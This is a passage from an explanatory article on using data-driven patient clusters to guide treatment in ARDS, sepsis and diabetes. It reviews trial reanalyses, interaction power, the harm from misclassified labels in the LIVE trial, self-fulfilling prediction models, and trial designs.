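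The highest-scoring treatments differed between clusters, and Hilders and colleagues suggest that tailored treatment could improve outcomes. But *Q* still compares patients whose doctors chose different treatments, and it holds constant only which of the six clusters a patient belongs to. Within a cluster, a patient on a high dose of blood-pressure drugs is probably in deeper shock than one on a low dose. The scores include the effect of that difference, as the comparison did in the example of the useless drug.

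The algorithm also favoured a wider range of treatments than doctors had used. Doctors mostly gave low doses of blood-pressure drugs with varying amounts of fluid, so the scores for other combinations are based on fewer patients, who often had unusual reasons for their treatment. Nobody has treated patients according to the scores, so there are no outcomes to show whether doing so helps. Hilders and colleagues call the work exploratory and say that clinical use would require prospective validation.

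### Simvastatin in the two ARDS groups

A completed randomised trial provides the comparison that records lack. If researchers assign patients to clusters using only data from before randomisation, then who received the drug is random within every cluster.

HARP-2 compared simvastatin, a cholesterol drug that also reduces inflammation, with a placebo in 540 patients with ARDS in the UK and Ireland. It found no benefit. *Acute respiratory distress syndrome subphenotypes and differential response to simvastatin* (Calfee, Delucchi and colleagues, 2018) reports a latent class analysis of the trial's baseline data, including two inflammatory proteins. The analysis again found a hyperinflammatory group (35% of patients) and a hypoinflammatory group. In the hyperinflammatory group, 27 of 84 patients on simvastatin died within 28 days (32%), compared with 46 of 102 on placebo (45%). In the hypoinflammatory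 group, 30 of 175 patients on simvastatin died (17%), compared with 29 of 178 on placebo (16%).

Calfee and colleagues report three p-values that are easy to misinterpret. The smallest, below 0.0001, compares the survival curves of all four combinations of group and treatment. Those curves would have differed even if simvastatin had no effect, because hyperinflammatory patients died more than twice as often as the other patients. The second, 0.008, compares simvastatin with placebo among hyperinflammatory patients only. It is evidence that simvastatin helped those patients, but it does not test whether the drug's effect differed between the groups. It also depends on when patients died, since comparing only the number of deaths by day 28 gives a p-value of about 0.07.

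The third p-value, which tests the interaction, is 0.14. The odds ratio for death on simvastatin was 0.58 in the hyperinflammatory group and 1.06 in the hypoinflammatory group. The ratio of these odds ratios is 0.54, with a 95% interval of about 0.24 to 1.23. The results are therefore compatible with either a very large difference in response between the groups or no difference.

The result still deserved to be taken seriously. The team examined only one way of dividing the patients and had predicted in advance that the hyperinflammatory group would benefit. In earlier trials, the same two groups had seemed to respond differently to ventilator pressure and to fluids. Dividing the HARP-2 patients by a standard severity score showed no such difference. Calfee and colleagues still say a prospective trial must come before any treatment recommendation.

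### Trying to repeat the result with rosuvastatin

The SAILS trial allowed a partial check. It had tested rosuvastatin, another statin, against placebo in 745 patients whose ARDS came from an infection, and had found no difference in mortality. According to the review *The discovery of biological subphenotypes in ARDS*, latent class analysis again divided the patients into two groups, with 37% in the hyperinflammatory one. Mortality at 60 days was 36.5% in the hyperinflammatory group and 20.9% in the other.

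So the two groups again differed in outlook but not in their response to treatment, and rosuvastatin did not clearly help either group. Sinha and colleagues, in their study of ARDS patients outside trials, count five trials in which the two groups had appeared and only three, not including SAILS, in which they had responded differently to treatment. The SAILS result makes chance a more plausible explanation for the HARP-2 finding, but it does not refute that finding, because the two statins may work differently and SAILS enrolled only patients with infections.

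Zhang and Qiu (2020), in *Derivation of "specific population who could benefit from rosuvastatin"*, divided the SAILS patients differently and found a benefit. They ran consensus k-means on routine clinical variables from 585 patients, obtained four clusters, and looked for any in which rosuvastatin reduced mortality with p below 0.05. It did so in one cluster, with a hazard ratio of 0.29 (confidence interval 0.09 to 0.93, p = 0.027). If a drug does nothing, four tests have about a 19% chance of producing at least one significant result. The usual correction for four tests would require a p-value below 0.0125, and 0.027 is above that threshold. A hazard ratio of 0.29 would also make rosuvastatin one of the most effective drugs in intensive care, which is a reason to doubt the estimate.

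### Other trial reanalyses

The clearest interaction so far involves activated protein C, an anticlotting and anti-inflammatory drug for sepsis. Sinha, Kerchberger and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying molecular phenotypes in sepsis*, first used latent class analysis to show that the two ARDS groups also appear in patients with sepsis, even after excluding everyone with ARDS. They then analyzed PROWESS-SHOCK, a trial of activated protein C in 1,680 patients that had shown no overall benefit. The trial had too few blood markers, so they assigned patients to the two groups with a classifier that uses vital signs and routine laboratory results.

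Hyperinflammatory patients died less often on the drug, and hypoinflammatory patients died more often (interaction p = 0.0043). The team had predicted the benefit because hyperinflammatory patients have low levels of protein C. They had also predicted that hypoinflammatory patients in another trial, VASST, would do better on vasopressin than on norepinephrine, two drugs that raise blood pressure. That prediction failed (interaction p = 0.72).

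Sinha and colleagues leave open whether the PROWESS-SHOCK groups are prognostic, predictive or both. Activated protein C causes bleeding, so it could resemble the fourth drug in the table above, with the same relative benefit for everyone and a fixed risk of harm. It would then do more good than harm in sicker patients, but more harm than good in those who are less sick. The evidence is somewhat against this, because researchers in the original trial found no difference in the drug's effect when they divided patients by severity or by protein C level.

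ProCESS, a trial in early septic shock, tested early goal-directed therapy, a protocol that uses repeated measurements to guide fluids, drugs and transfusions. *Identification of a hyperinflammatory sepsis phenotype using protein biomarker and clinical data* used latent class analysis to divide 543 of the trial's patients into two classes, based on variables that included blood markers. Mortality in the smaller class was 58% with the protocol and 23% with usual care. The corresponding figures for the larger class were 16% and 17%, according to the review *Aiming for precision*. The difference in the smaller class is large, but that class had only 66 patients, divided between treatment arms, so a few more or fewer deaths would have changed the result.

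| Trial and treatment | Higher-risk group: mortality with treatment and with control | Lower-risk group: mortality with treatment and with control | Interaction p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARP-2, simvastatin | 32% and 45% | 17% and 16% | 0.14 |
| PROWESS-SHOCK, activated protein C | 32% and 39% | 23% and 17% | 0.0043 |
| ProCESS, early goal-directed therapy | 58% and 23% | 16% and 17% | 0.05 |

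A trial comparing generous with restricted fluids gives the ProCESS result some support. *Sepsis phenotyping and differential response to fluid resuscitation* reports that 28-day mortality in one subphenotype was 41% with generous fluids and 27% with restricted fluids, while in the other it was 9% with either. Both trials suggest that intensive fluid treatment harms the sicker group. Together they are more persuasive than either result alone, although the groups and treatments were not identical.

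Gene activity may also separate patients by response. A later analysis of VANISH, a septic shock trial that randomised patients to hydrocortisone or placebo, grouped patients by gene activity in the blood. According to Rajendran and colleagues, steroids harmed patients with an adaptive immune profile compared with those who had an innate one. The innate response is the body's fast general defence, and the adaptive response is slower and aimed at a particular microbe. The finding fits the idea that suppressing immunity is dangerous in patients whose immune systems are working well. But Rajendran and colleagues also note that the activity of genes related to the body's own steroid hormones did not predict response in randomised trials, so a plausible mechanism is not enough to show that a grouping predicts response.

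### How many patients an interaction needs

HARP-2 and PROWESS-SHOCK found interactions of almost the same size, with an absolute benefit about 13 to 14 percentage points greater in the hyperinflammatory group. PROWESS-SHOCK had three times as many patients, which largely explains why only its interaction was significant.

The arithmetic is simple. Suppose that a trial randomises *N* patients equally between two arms, and that the outcome has variance $\sigma^2$. The variance of the estimated treatment effect is $4\sigma^2/N$. In a cluster that holds a share *q* of the patients it is $4\sigma^2/(qN)$. The interaction is the difference between the effects in two clusters, so their variances add:

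$$\frac{4\sigma^2}{qN}+\frac{4\sigma^2}{(1-q)N}=\frac{4\sigma^2}{N}\times\frac{1}{q(1-q)}.$$

If two clusters are the same size and the interaction is as large as the main effect, a trial needs four times as many patients to detect the interaction as to detect the main effect. For example, about 580 patients give an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 30% to 20%. A trial would need about 2,300 to have the same chance of detecting that this average benefit of 10 points is 15 points in one cluster and 5 in the other. If the interaction is half as large as the main effect, the multiple is 16. Unequal clusters also require more patients. With 18% of patients in the hyperinflammatory group, as in PHIND, the multiple for an interaction as large as the main effect is 6.8 instead of 4.

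Investigators normally enroll only enough patients to detect a trial's main effect, so most reanalyses have too few to detect an interaction. If the true interaction in HARP-2 were as large as the estimate, a trial of that size would have had only about a 30% chance of finding it significant. A p-value of 0.14 for an interaction is therefore poor evidence that clusters respond alike. Small trials also exaggerate the interactions they do detect, because only unusually large estimates reach significance.

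In after-the-fact analyses, researchers can also choose the trial, the clustering method, the number of clusters, the outcome and the scale once they know the results. If they run 20 independent tests and there are no real interactions, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 is 64%. In PROWESS-SHOCK, different clusterings gave different results. Before Sinha and colleagues found their interaction, other researchers had run latent class analysis on the same trial using only clinical variables, and their six classes did not differ significantly in response to treatment.

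The strength of the evidence for a published interaction depends partly on how many analyses were run, which is hard to learn from the paper that reports it. Lists of such findings can also make them look firmer than they are. For the SENECA groups, *Clinical subphenotypes and molecular endotypes in sepsis* lists a benefit from activated protein C in γ, harm from early goal-directed therapy in δ, and benefits from two other drugs. When the SENECA team tested for interactions in the three trials it analyzed, only the one with early goal-directed therapy was significant.

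### SENECA's simulated trials

Seymour and colleagues used those three trials to examine how much the mix of clusters could change a trial's conclusion. If cluster *j* makes up a share $q_j$ of the patients and the treatment's benefit in that cluster is $B_j$, the benefit in the whole trial is $\sum_j q_jB_j$. Two trials of the same treatment could therefore reach opposite results because they enrolled the clusters in different proportions.

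After assigning the trial participants to the four SENECA groups, the team simulated new trials by drawing patients at random, with replacement, from each finished trial while raising or lowering the share of one group. They repeated this 10,000 times for each scenario and counted how often the simulated trial found benefit, harm or no difference.

| Trial and treatment | Mix of patients | Simulated trials finding benefit | Finding no difference | Finding harm |
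|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProCESS, early goal-directed therapy | As enrolled | 0% | 85% | 15% |
| ProCESS | Mostly α | 35% | – | – |
| ProCESS | Half δ | – | – | Over 60% |
| ACCESS, eritoran | As enrolled | 0% | 91% | 9% |
| ACCESS | δ raised from 14% to 44% | – | – | 29% |
| PROWESS, activated protein C | As enrolled | 82% | – | – |
| PROWESS | Mostly α | – | 50% | – |

In the simulations, doubling the share of δ patients in ProCESS raised the average organ failure score only from 7.2 to 8.6, so two trials could report similar patient characteristics and still differ in the mix of clusters that determines their results. Seymour and colleagues suggest that this could explain why early goal-directed therapy looked beneficial in its first trial, made no difference in ProCESS and seemed harmful in two trials in poorer countries.

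But the simulations cannot show that the groups respond differently, because they assume that the response observed in each group is the true one. If a few more δ patients died on early goal-directed therapy by chance, drawing δ patients more often makes the therapy look harmful. Repeating the simulation ten thousand times does not correct this, because every run reuses the same patients. The evidence that the groups respond differently is the interaction test on the real data, which was significant in one of three trials. Three such tests would have a 14% chance of producing at least one significant result even if no group responded differently to any of the treatments. The team did not correct for multiple comparisons and calls these analyses exploratory.

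The researchers did check whether severity could produce the same pattern. When they varied the mix of severity quartiles in ProCESS instead of the mix of clusters, the conclusions changed less. This suggests that the clusters carry some information beyond severity, though the evidence comes from the same patients.

### Clusters compared with individual predictions

Someone who wants to know whether a patient will benefit does not have to use clusters at all. With data from a randomised trial, an analyst can train a model to predict death from a patient's characteristics and treatment, then run it twice for each patient:

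$$\hat b(x)=\hat P(\text{death}\mid x,\text{usual care})-\hat P(\text{death}\mid x,\text{treatment}).$$

Clustering groups patients by overall similarity, but patients in the same cluster may differ in the one feature that determines whether a drug works. A model that predicts each patient's benefit from the drug is designed to find that feature directly.

Talisa, Yende and colleagues (2025), in *Relationship Between Phenotyping and Individualized Absolute Risk Differences in Sepsis*, compared grouping patients with predicting each patient's benefit from early goal-directed therapy. They sorted 829 patients in ProCESS and 1,588 in ARISE, a similar trial, into the SENECA groups and used a published model to make the individual predictions. On average, the therapy reduced mortality in the β group by 8.5 percentage points, with an interval from −0.4 to 17.5. But the predictions for individual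 β patients ranged from a 16-point reduction to a 29-point increase. The model predicted that the therapy would raise the risk of death for 39% of β patients, who would still receive it if doctors relied on the group average.

Nobody can observe the same patient both with and without treatment, so researchers cannot directly check a model's prediction of how much each patient will benefit. A model with many variables can also produce widely varying predictions from noise. Researchers can test such a model in a new trial by grouping patients by predicted benefit and comparing the treatment arms within each group. Without that test, a wide range of predictions shows that the model disagrees with the clusters, but not which is right. Individual predictions can also be poor. A model that Rajendran and colleagues built to choose steroid treatment for each patient had an AUC of only 0.57 for predicting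 death.

Even without the individual predictions, the study by Talisa and colleagues weakens the case for using the SENECA groups to guide treatment. In SENECA's simulations of ProCESS, the therapy looked better with more α patients and worse with more δ patients. With ARISE included, the groups that stood out were instead β, which the therapy seemed to help, and γ, which it seemed to harm. The outcomes differed slightly, but a dependable guide to treatment should not change so much when a second trial is added.

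### The type 2 diabetes subgroups

Clusters' responses to treatment are easier to compare in diabetes, because the trials are large and the outcome is a blood test that every patient has. In 2018, Swedish and Finnish researchers proposed five subgroups of adult diabetes by clustering patients on six measurements, including age at diagnosis, body mass index and estimates of insulin production and resistance. The subgroups differed in how fast the disease progressed and which complications followed.

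In *Disease progression and treatment response in data-driven subgroups of type 2 diabetes compared with models based on simple clinical features*, Dennis, Shields and colleagues (2019) found similar clusters among the 4,351 participants of ADOPT, a drug trial. The clusters differed in how quickly blood sugar rose, but age at diagnosis alone explained about as much of the variation. They also differed in rates of chronic kidney disease, but a single measure of kidney function at the start of the trial predicted the disease better.

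Response to treatment differed between clusters. Patients in the cluster with severe insulin resistance did particularly well on thiazolidinediones, and those in a milder, older cluster did well on sulfonylureas. Dennis and colleagues then used a second trial, RECORD, to compare two ways of choosing a drug for each patient. Choosing with a model based on sex, body mass index, age at diagnosis and current blood sugar worked better than choosing by cluster.

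The clusters here were predictive, but simpler information worked better, which is a serious problem for clustering. A cluster label leads to the same advice for a patient at the centre of the cluster and one at its edge, while a model can use each patient's exact values. Later work has continued to use ordinary features. In TriMaster, a trial published in 2023, patients took three diabetes drugs in turn, and body mass index and kidney function helped to predict which drug lowered a patient's blood sugar more.

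### When clusters may still be worth using

The diabetes result may not apply to sepsis. Ordinary measurements such as body mass index are closely tied to how diabetes drugs work, but doctors have no such measurements for most sepsis drugs. In PROWESS-SHOCK, severity and protein C levels did not identify who benefited, but the hyperinflammatory label did. That label may reflect a shared mechanism, since the same group appears in ARDS and in sepsis without ARDS. In the two sepsis cohorts that Sinha and colleagues studied, hyperinflammatory patients were also two to three times as likely to have bacteria in their blood. The researchers suggest that the group may be a treatable trait found across diagnoses.

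Clusters are also easier to explain than groups formed from predicted treatment effects. *From Unsupervised Subgroups to Hypothetical State-Intervention Policies* (Acharya and Yener, 2026) describes an analysis that tried both approaches on ENGAGE AF-TIMI 48, a trial of two anticoagulants in atrial fibrillation. Grouping patients by predicted effect separated them more sharply by response, but clusters of baseline characteristics were easier to describe. A doctor can check whether a patient fits a description such as "in shock, with high inflammation and failing kidneys" more easily than they can check a score from several hundred decision trees.

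Fixed clusters also have a statistical advantage. Researchers can define two groups once, then use one interaction test per drug to check whether the groups respond differently. Predicting individual benefit requires a new model for each drug, and a lot of data to estimate how each of many features changes that drug's effect. Fixed clusters lose this advantage if researchers recluster the patients in each trial until they find a group that benefits.

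Neither approach is clearly better overall. Acharya and Yener cite a comparison of several methods in three ARDS trials, where no single method consistently found differences in response. The findings often depended on the algorithm, its random starting point and whether the data included blood markers. In Acharya and Yener's own analysis of survey and diabetes data, groups based on estimated effects led to no better decisions than clusters did, though the analysis was observational and looked at hypothetical changes such as losing weight.

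It therefore makes sense to compare any proposed cluster with a severity score and a model of ordinary clinical features in the same trial data, and to prefer the cluster only if it predicts response at least as well. The hyperinflammatory group is the strongest candidate for further testing, and reanalyses like these led to PANTHER and other new trials. But Sinha and colleagues call routine identification of the groups in hospitals "currently unwarranted", and for now they see the groups as a way for researchers to organise trials.

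## The harm of acting on untested clusters

The best evidence that treating patients by group can harm them comes from LIVE, a French trial of ventilator settings in ARDS. Clinicians, not an algorithm, defined its two groups, focal and non-focal ARDS. In focal ARDS, only the lower and back parts of the lungs have filled with fluid or collapsed, while non-focal ARDS affects the lungs more widely. Doctors at each hospital classified each patient before randomisation, using a CT scan or, if the patient was too ill to move, a chest X-ray.

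### What happened to misclassified patients in LIVE

In *Personalised mechanical ventilation tailored to lung morphology versus low positive end-expiratory pressure*, Constantin, Jabaudon and colleagues (2019) randomised 420 patients in 20 intensive care units and analysed 400 of them. The two groups' ventilator settings differed mainly in breath size and in PEEP, the pressure a ventilator keeps in the lungs between breaths to hold them open.

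| | Standard care | Tailored care, focal | Tailored care, non-focal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breath size, mL per kg of predicted weight | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| PEEP | Low | Low | High |
| Other measures | Early face-down positioning encouraged | Face-down positioning | Brief high pressure to reopen collapsed lung |

Tailored care made no difference to 90-day mortality overall (hazard ratio 1.01, 95% interval 0.61 to 1.66). Experts who then reviewed the images concluded that the hospitals had put 85 patients (21%) in the wrong group. Among misclassified patients, 26 of 40 died with tailored care (65%), compared with 18 of 57 with standard care (32%).

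Those two groups add up to 97 patients, not 85. A follow-up by some of the same researchers, *One-year patient outcomes based on lung morphology in acute respiratory distress syndrome* (Blanchard, Godet and colleagues, 2022), reports that 24% of patients were misclassified, which fits 97 of 400. Its patient counts also confirm the 40 in the tailored group. The total therefore appears to be 97, but it is unclear where the 85 came from.

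This is a subgroup analysis with few patients, and the 95% interval for the difference of 33 percentage points runs from about 14 to 53. It also assumes that experts judged the images from both arms in the same way. They found that 20% of patients in the tailored arm and 28% in the control arm had been misclassified, a gap that could be due to chance. Still, the evidence is stronger than for most subgroup findings, because the hospitals took the images before randomisation and the test for whether tailoring had a different effect in misclassified patients gave p < 0.001.

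A plausible mechanism for the harm is that high pressure overstretches the healthy, already open areas of lung in patients with focal ARDS. According to the review *The paradox of mechanical ventilation*, 80% of focal patients who received the high-pressure strategy in LIVE died, compared with 20% of those treated with moderate pressure and face-down positioning. The 80% figure is based on at most 40 patients. The trial also changed several settings at once, so it cannot show which one caused the harm.

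The evidence that tailoring helped correctly classified patients is weaker. Spinelli, Grieco and Mauri (2019), in *A personalized approach to the acute respiratory distress syndrome*, report that 29 of 156 such patients died with tailored care (19%), compared with 58 of 204 controls (28%), a difference that is just statistically significant. But the 204 controls are the whole control arm, including 57 misclassified patients. Without them, 40 of 147 controls died (27%). Mortality was then about 9 percentage points lower with tailored care, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 point higher to 18 points lower.

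In total, 55 of the 196 patients given tailored care died, as did 58 of the 204 given standard care, or 28% in each arm. If a hospital had adopted the protocol without a control group, its mortality would have looked normal, and nobody would have had a reason to look for the about 13 extra deaths among the misclassified patients.

### How much benefit must offset the wrong labels

Let *m* be the share of patients with the wrong label, *L* the survival that each of them loses, and *G* the survival that each correctly labelled patient gains. The policy does no net harm if

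$$(1-m)\,G\ge mL,\qquad\text{so}\qquad G\ge\frac{mL}{1-m}.$$

With 21% of patients misassigned and losing 33 points each, the other 79% must gain about 9 points each (0.21 × 33 / 0.79) to offset the loss. This is almost exactly the gain estimated in LIVE. The match does not independently confirm either figure, because gains and losses had to roughly cancel for the two arms to have the same mortality.

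The required gain depends heavily on both inputs. The columns below use the LIVE estimate of the loss and the two ends of its interval.

| Share with the wrong label | Gain needed if the loss is 14 points | If the loss is 33 points | If the loss is 53 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 1.9 | 4.5 | 7.2 |
| 21% | 3.7 | 8.8 | 14.1 |
| 24% | 4.4 | 10.4 | 16.7 |
| 50% | 14 | 33 | 53 |

The last row matters for clusters from health records. When researchers reran the SENECA method in three European cities, about half of the patients got a different label from the one the original centroids gave them. No expert can look at a scan and say which label is right, as experts could in LIVE, so a hospital that treats by cluster may have no way to count its misassigned patients except by seeing who does badly on the treatment.

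Rearranging the formula shows that a policy does more good than harm as long as the share of patients misassigned is below $G/(G+L)$. In LIVE this limit was about 20%, because a wrong label harmed a patient nearly four times as much as a right one helped. In the reanalysis of activated protein C for sepsis, mortality was 7 percentage points lower with the drug in hyperinflammatory patients and 6 points higher in the others. If those estimates are right, giving the drug to everyone labelled hyperinflammatory would do more good than harm even if half of those labels were wrong. A cluster policy is most dangerous when the treatment for one group harms the other, which is also when the case for separating the groups seems strongest.

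### What PEGASUS has found so far

PEGASUS is an international trial of the same idea, but it sorts patients using lung ultrasound. Sinnige, Smit and colleagues (2024) attribute the errors in LIVE to inconsistent reading of images, mostly chest X-rays, in the PEGASUS protocol, *Personalized mechanical ventilation guided by ultrasound in patients with acute respiratory distress*. Staff can do lung ultrasound at the bedside, and it had matched CT in 89% of patients. The team plans to randomise 538 patients and compare deaths within 90 days.

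The trial has not yet reported whether tailored ventilation saves lives. Its completion date is November 2027, according to a copy of its registry entry on Tundra Space updated in May 2026. The only results so far come from a pilot phase, reported in *Personalized mechanical ventilation guided by lung ultrasound in patients with ARDS* (Sinnige, Smit and colleagues, 2025), which checked the labels of the first 80 patients. Three experts reviewed the ultrasound images without knowing the local doctor's label, and they disagreed with it in 8 of 68 usable examinations (12%). In six of those eight, the experts had also disagreed with one another. In one of the other two, staff noticed the mistake soon after randomisation and changed the settings, which left one patient with a clearly wrong label and the wrong treatment.

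This is a big improvement on LIVE, but it measures whether people read an ultrasound the same way, not whether the ultrasound is right. Ultrasound and CT disagree in 11% of cases. If reading errors were independent of those disagreements, about 20% of patients would still have a label that doesn't match their CT scan. The true figure is probably lower, because both kinds of error are likely to affect the same borderline patients. These patients may also be harmed less by the wrong settings than patients whose scans are clear.

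### Withholding treatment from patients who seem not to respond

LIVE measured the harm from giving patients a treatment meant for another group. The evidence for other causes of harm is weaker, and for clusters in particular, these causes are plausible but have not been demonstrated.

A hospital may stop giving an effective drug to a cluster of patients that seems not to respond to it. Chance can easily create such a cluster. In the earlier example, a 580-patient trial tests a drug that cuts mortality from 30% to 20%. Suppose the drug works equally well in every kind of patient. In a cluster with 18% of the patients, or about 104 people, the trial would have a 78% chance of finding no significant benefit and a 12% chance of finding no benefit at all or even apparent harm. If doctors then withheld the drug from the cluster, 10 more patients in every 100 would die. Apparent harm, such as that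 from steroids in one group of VANISH patients, calls for the same caution, because withholding a drug protects people only if the harm is real.

Doctors can also go wrong by assuming that patients with a poor prognosis will respond poorly to treatment. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical cancer centre that wants to reduce overtreatment with palliative radiotherapy. The centre decides to keep treating only the patients with the longest predicted survival, using a model that predicts shorter survival for patients with faster-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre stops treating the patients who would have benefited and keeps treating those who would not, even though every prediction may have been accurate.

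### Labels that make themselves come true

After the cancer centre changes its policy, patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner than before, so the model seems to predict even better. Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a prediction model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises once doctors act on it. They prove that a self-fulfilling model can harm patients, and their simulations show that this does not require an unusually large treatment effect.

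The same can happen with a cluster label. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients in each of two clusters and gives all of them a treatment that lowers mortality in the high-risk cluster from 70% to 50%.

| What the hospital does | Mortality, low-risk cluster | Mortality, high-risk cluster | Total deaths | AUC of the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treats everyone, as before | 20% | 50% | 700 | 0.66 |
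| Withholds treatment from the high-risk cluster | 20% | 70% | 900 | 0.75 |
| Gives the high-risk cluster extra, effective care | 20% | 30% | 500 | 0.57 |

The AUC rises under the policy that kills 200 people and falls under the one that saves 200, so a hospital that monitored only the AUC would keep the harmful policy and drop the good one. Comparing predicted with observed mortality would at least show that something had changed, because predicted mortality was 50% and observed mortality was 70%. But hospitals usually respond to such a gap by updating the model, which can make matters worse.

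Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, describe a hypothetical feedback loop involving ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A hospital offers ECMO only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model predicts a 9% chance of survival for patients with severe ARDS who have had a stem-cell transplant, so they no longer receive ECMO, and they die. When the hospital retrains the model on the new data, the prediction falls to 0%. ECMO may have improved enough to save some of these patients, but the new data can't show this because none of them received it.

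Evidence comes from patients in a coma after cardiac arrest, though their doctors predict recovery from examinations and tests rather than clusters. In the United States, doctors withdraw life support from 40–80% of these patients, according to *Guidelines for Neuroprognostication in Comatose Adult Survivors of Cardiac Arrest*, probably after predicting a poor recovery. *Use of Prognostication Instruments in Prognostication Procedures of Postanoxic Coma Patients*, a retrospective study, found that doctors had limited treatment early in about a third of the patients whose prognosis was uncertain.

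A poor prognosis changes care, and death often follows, but it is much harder to establish how many of these patients would otherwise have recovered. As *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* points out, nobody can discover that a prognosis was wrong once the patient has died without treatment. Mertens (2024), in *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine*, distinguishes predictions that change the outcome from those that change only how the outcome comes about. If the patient would have died anyway, the prediction is of the second kind, but both kinds look the same in hospital records.

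A cluster label could lead doctors to give less treatment even if nobody recommends it. In PHIND, 51% of hyperinflammatory patients died within 60 days, and a doctor who knew this might be less willing to continue intensive care. But 43 of the 88 patients survived under doctors who could not see the label, and nobody knows whether as many would have survived if the doctors had seen it.

### Clusters that reflect access to care

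Health records cover people who reached a hospital, and are most complete for those who came often. Rennie Naidoo's opinion article about southern Africa, *Smarter healthcare, unequal outcomes?* (Wits University, 2026), warns that an apparently objective measure of need may reflect who can get to a clinic and which clinics have digital systems. Long likewise warns that clustering can pick up inequalities in how hospitals deliver and record care.

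Clusters based on diagnosis codes can mislead doctors by making some patients look sicker than they are and others healthier. Suppose two people have the same illnesses, but one lives near the hospital and has been admitted six times, while the other lives far away and has been admitted once. ATLAS-AF showed that patients with repeat admissions have more diagnosis codes, so the first person may be put in a cluster labelled as having many other illnesses, while the second looks healthy. If the hospital then offers extra follow-up to the sicker-looking cluster, the person who found it hardest to attend gets the least help, and their record still lists few diagnoses.

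People who have had poor care can also look like hopeless cases. If a group has historically received worse treatment, it will have had a higher death rate, and an accurate model will predict that this will continue. Van Amsterdam and colleagues warn that doctors who withhold scarce treatment because of that prediction will perpetuate the unfairness. Removing race or income from the variables would not solve this, because the number of visits, missing tests and late diagnoses carry much of the same information.

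These arguments are convincing, but they do not show how often clusters harm underserved patients. Before using a cluster, a hospital can check its own data for warning signs. It could compare cluster membership by distance from the hospital, language and insurance, and then check whether patients in the same cluster with the same test results had received the same care. Comparing mortality alone would not be enough, because worse care can produce a real difference in deaths between clusters.

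### Changes in records and practice after launch

A fixed rule can also start to label the same kind of patient differently. Suppose a hospital fills in missing bilirubin results with the median, then begins to test everyone on arrival. Patients who would have been assigned the median now have their true values, and some fall into another cluster although their illness is no different. Switching to a new assay can also change patients' labels, as the comparison of devices in PHIND showed.

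The label can cause drift as well. Balcarcel and colleagues use the term model drift for changes in the link between patients' measurements and outcomes that arise because doctors acted on a prediction. Acting on a cluster label may even change who belongs to the cluster. For example, if software advised doctors to move patients in the ATLAS-AF warfarin cluster to newer drugs and the doctors did so, the cluster would shrink. A manager could easily mistake this for an improvement in patients' health when only one of the variables that defined the cluster had changed. Some versions of the ARDS formula include the use of drugs that raise blood pressure, so a label that prompted doctors to start those drugs sooner could cause the formula to classify more patients as hyperinflammatory when it ran again.

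Good evidence shows that changes in practice move patients between clusters. The warfarin cluster's share of patients nearly halved in six years without any software involved. There is much less evidence that such moves have hurt anyone, partly because so few hospitals treat by cluster. Checking each cluster's size and each input's average every month would reveal most sudden shifts, though someone would still have to find out whether the patients or the records had changed.

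Refitting the clusters on recent data is a poor remedy on its own. The refitted groups may contain different people, and a trial of the old rule provides little evidence of how those people would respond to treatment. Balcarcel and colleagues argue that models need continuing updates to stay useful, but report little guidance on how to update them safely.

### Early adoption and later trials

Once a cluster is part of routine care, it becomes harder to find out whether using it helps patients. Doctors who believe in the label may refuse to randomize their patients, and those who agree may still use the label to treat patients in the usual-care arm. If a share *c* of the patients in that arm receive cluster-guided treatment, the difference between the arms shrinks to $1-c$ of its true size, and the trial needs $1/(1-c)^2$ times as many patients. If *c* is 30%, the trial has to be about twice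 as large. The hospital also stops collecting data on how patients in each cluster fare under usual care, which researchers would need to plan the trial.

Balcarcel and colleagues describe pressure to build prognostic models into record systems quickly, on the unstated assumption that this carries no risk. But there seems to be no documented case of early use of a cluster preventing a trial. The experience with lung patterns is more encouraging. After LIVE, researchers could have recommended tailored ventilation because mortality was lower in correctly classified patients, but they started another trial, PEGASUS. In its pilot phase, doctors kept only 3 of 127 eligible patients out of the trial because of their own clinical judgement.

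### The cost of waiting

Supporters of earlier use can reply that usual care also harms patients, because it gives one treatment to people who need different ones, and some of them die as a result. In the ART trial, doctors used high PEEP and repeated high-pressure manoeuvres for ARDS patients of every kind, and mortality rose. *The paradox of mechanical ventilation* attributes this to applying the strategy indiscriminately. On this view, waiting for a trial to finish before using clusters is also a treatment decision, and it rests on the unlikely assumption that all patients are alike.

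If tailored ventilation works, waiting for a trial will lead to avoidable deaths. Assuming that 12% of patients get the wrong label, as in the PEGASUS pilot, and that gains and losses are the same as in LIVE, tailoring would prevent three to four deaths per 100 patients. PEGASUS will have taken more than five years from its first patient to its planned completion. Over that time, a unit treating 100 such patients a year would have lost nearly 20 people it could have saved. Trials are also costly, and Balcarcel and colleagues note that practice can change so much during a trial that the model is out of date by the end.

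The LIVE data are also compatible with no benefit for correctly labelled patients. In that case, tailoring would cause about four extra deaths per 100 patients, and the unit that adopted it early would have lost about 20 people whom usual care would have saved. Because the potential gains and losses are similar in size, a doctor who adopts the policy now is making little better than an even bet.

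Usual care for ARDS is also less uniform and better tested than supporters of early use suggest. Doctors in the control arm of LIVE set PEEP according to how much oxygen each patient needed, and a randomised trial in unselected patients had already shown that ventilating with small breaths saves lives. ART is a poor example for supporters to cite, because doctors learned that its strategy was harmful only by comparing it with a control group. For clusters that might be right, the best way to reduce the harm of waiting is to start the trial sooner. Half of the participants then receive the new care straight away, and the other half avoid it if it turns out to be harmful.

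## Designing the randomised trial

A randomised trial can test whether patients in different clusters respond differently to a treatment, or whether using the clusters in care helps patients. Few trials can do both, so researchers need to decide which claim to test before choosing a design.

### Four designs

| Design | What researchers randomise | What the result shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
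| Stratified | Patients in every cluster, to treatment or control | The treatment's effect in each cluster, and how far those effects differ | Whether patients do better when doctors use the label |
| Enriched | Patients in one cluster only, to treatment or control | The treatment's effect in that cluster | Whether other clusters would benefit as much |
| Guided care, by patient | Patients, to cluster-guided or usual care | The combined effect of the label, the advice and the doctors' reaction | Whether the clusters differ in response |
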